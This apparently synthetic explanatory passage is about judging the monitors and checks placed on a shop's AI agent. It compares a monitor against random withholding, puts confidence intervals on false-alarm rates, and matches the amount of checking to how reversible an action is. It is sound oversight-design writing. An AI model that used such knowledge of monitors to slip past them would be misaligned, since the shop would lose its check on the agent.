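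A monitor can also look useful just because it stops a lot of runs. Gurram tested one that withheld suspicious answers. It reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have. The shop can make the same comparison for any check it buys or builds. If a check holds 20% of refunds and stops only 20% of the wrong ones, holding 20% of refunds at random would work just as well.

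Reported rates of false alarms need confidence intervals too. In the tests by Zhi and colleagues, none of the three checks on misplaced results blocked a legitimate action. Each check was tested on five combinations of task and fault. If each combination had the study's usual ten trials, each check's true false alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

The right amount of checking depends on the action. Rereading an order takes one quick call, so the agent can do it before every payment. Holding a refund for a clerk to review may make the customer wait a day. That delay makes sense for a large refund with a mismatched date, but not for every $5 refund. When an action is easy to reverse, such as adding a note to an order, the shop can let the agent act first and then check a sample of those actions itself.
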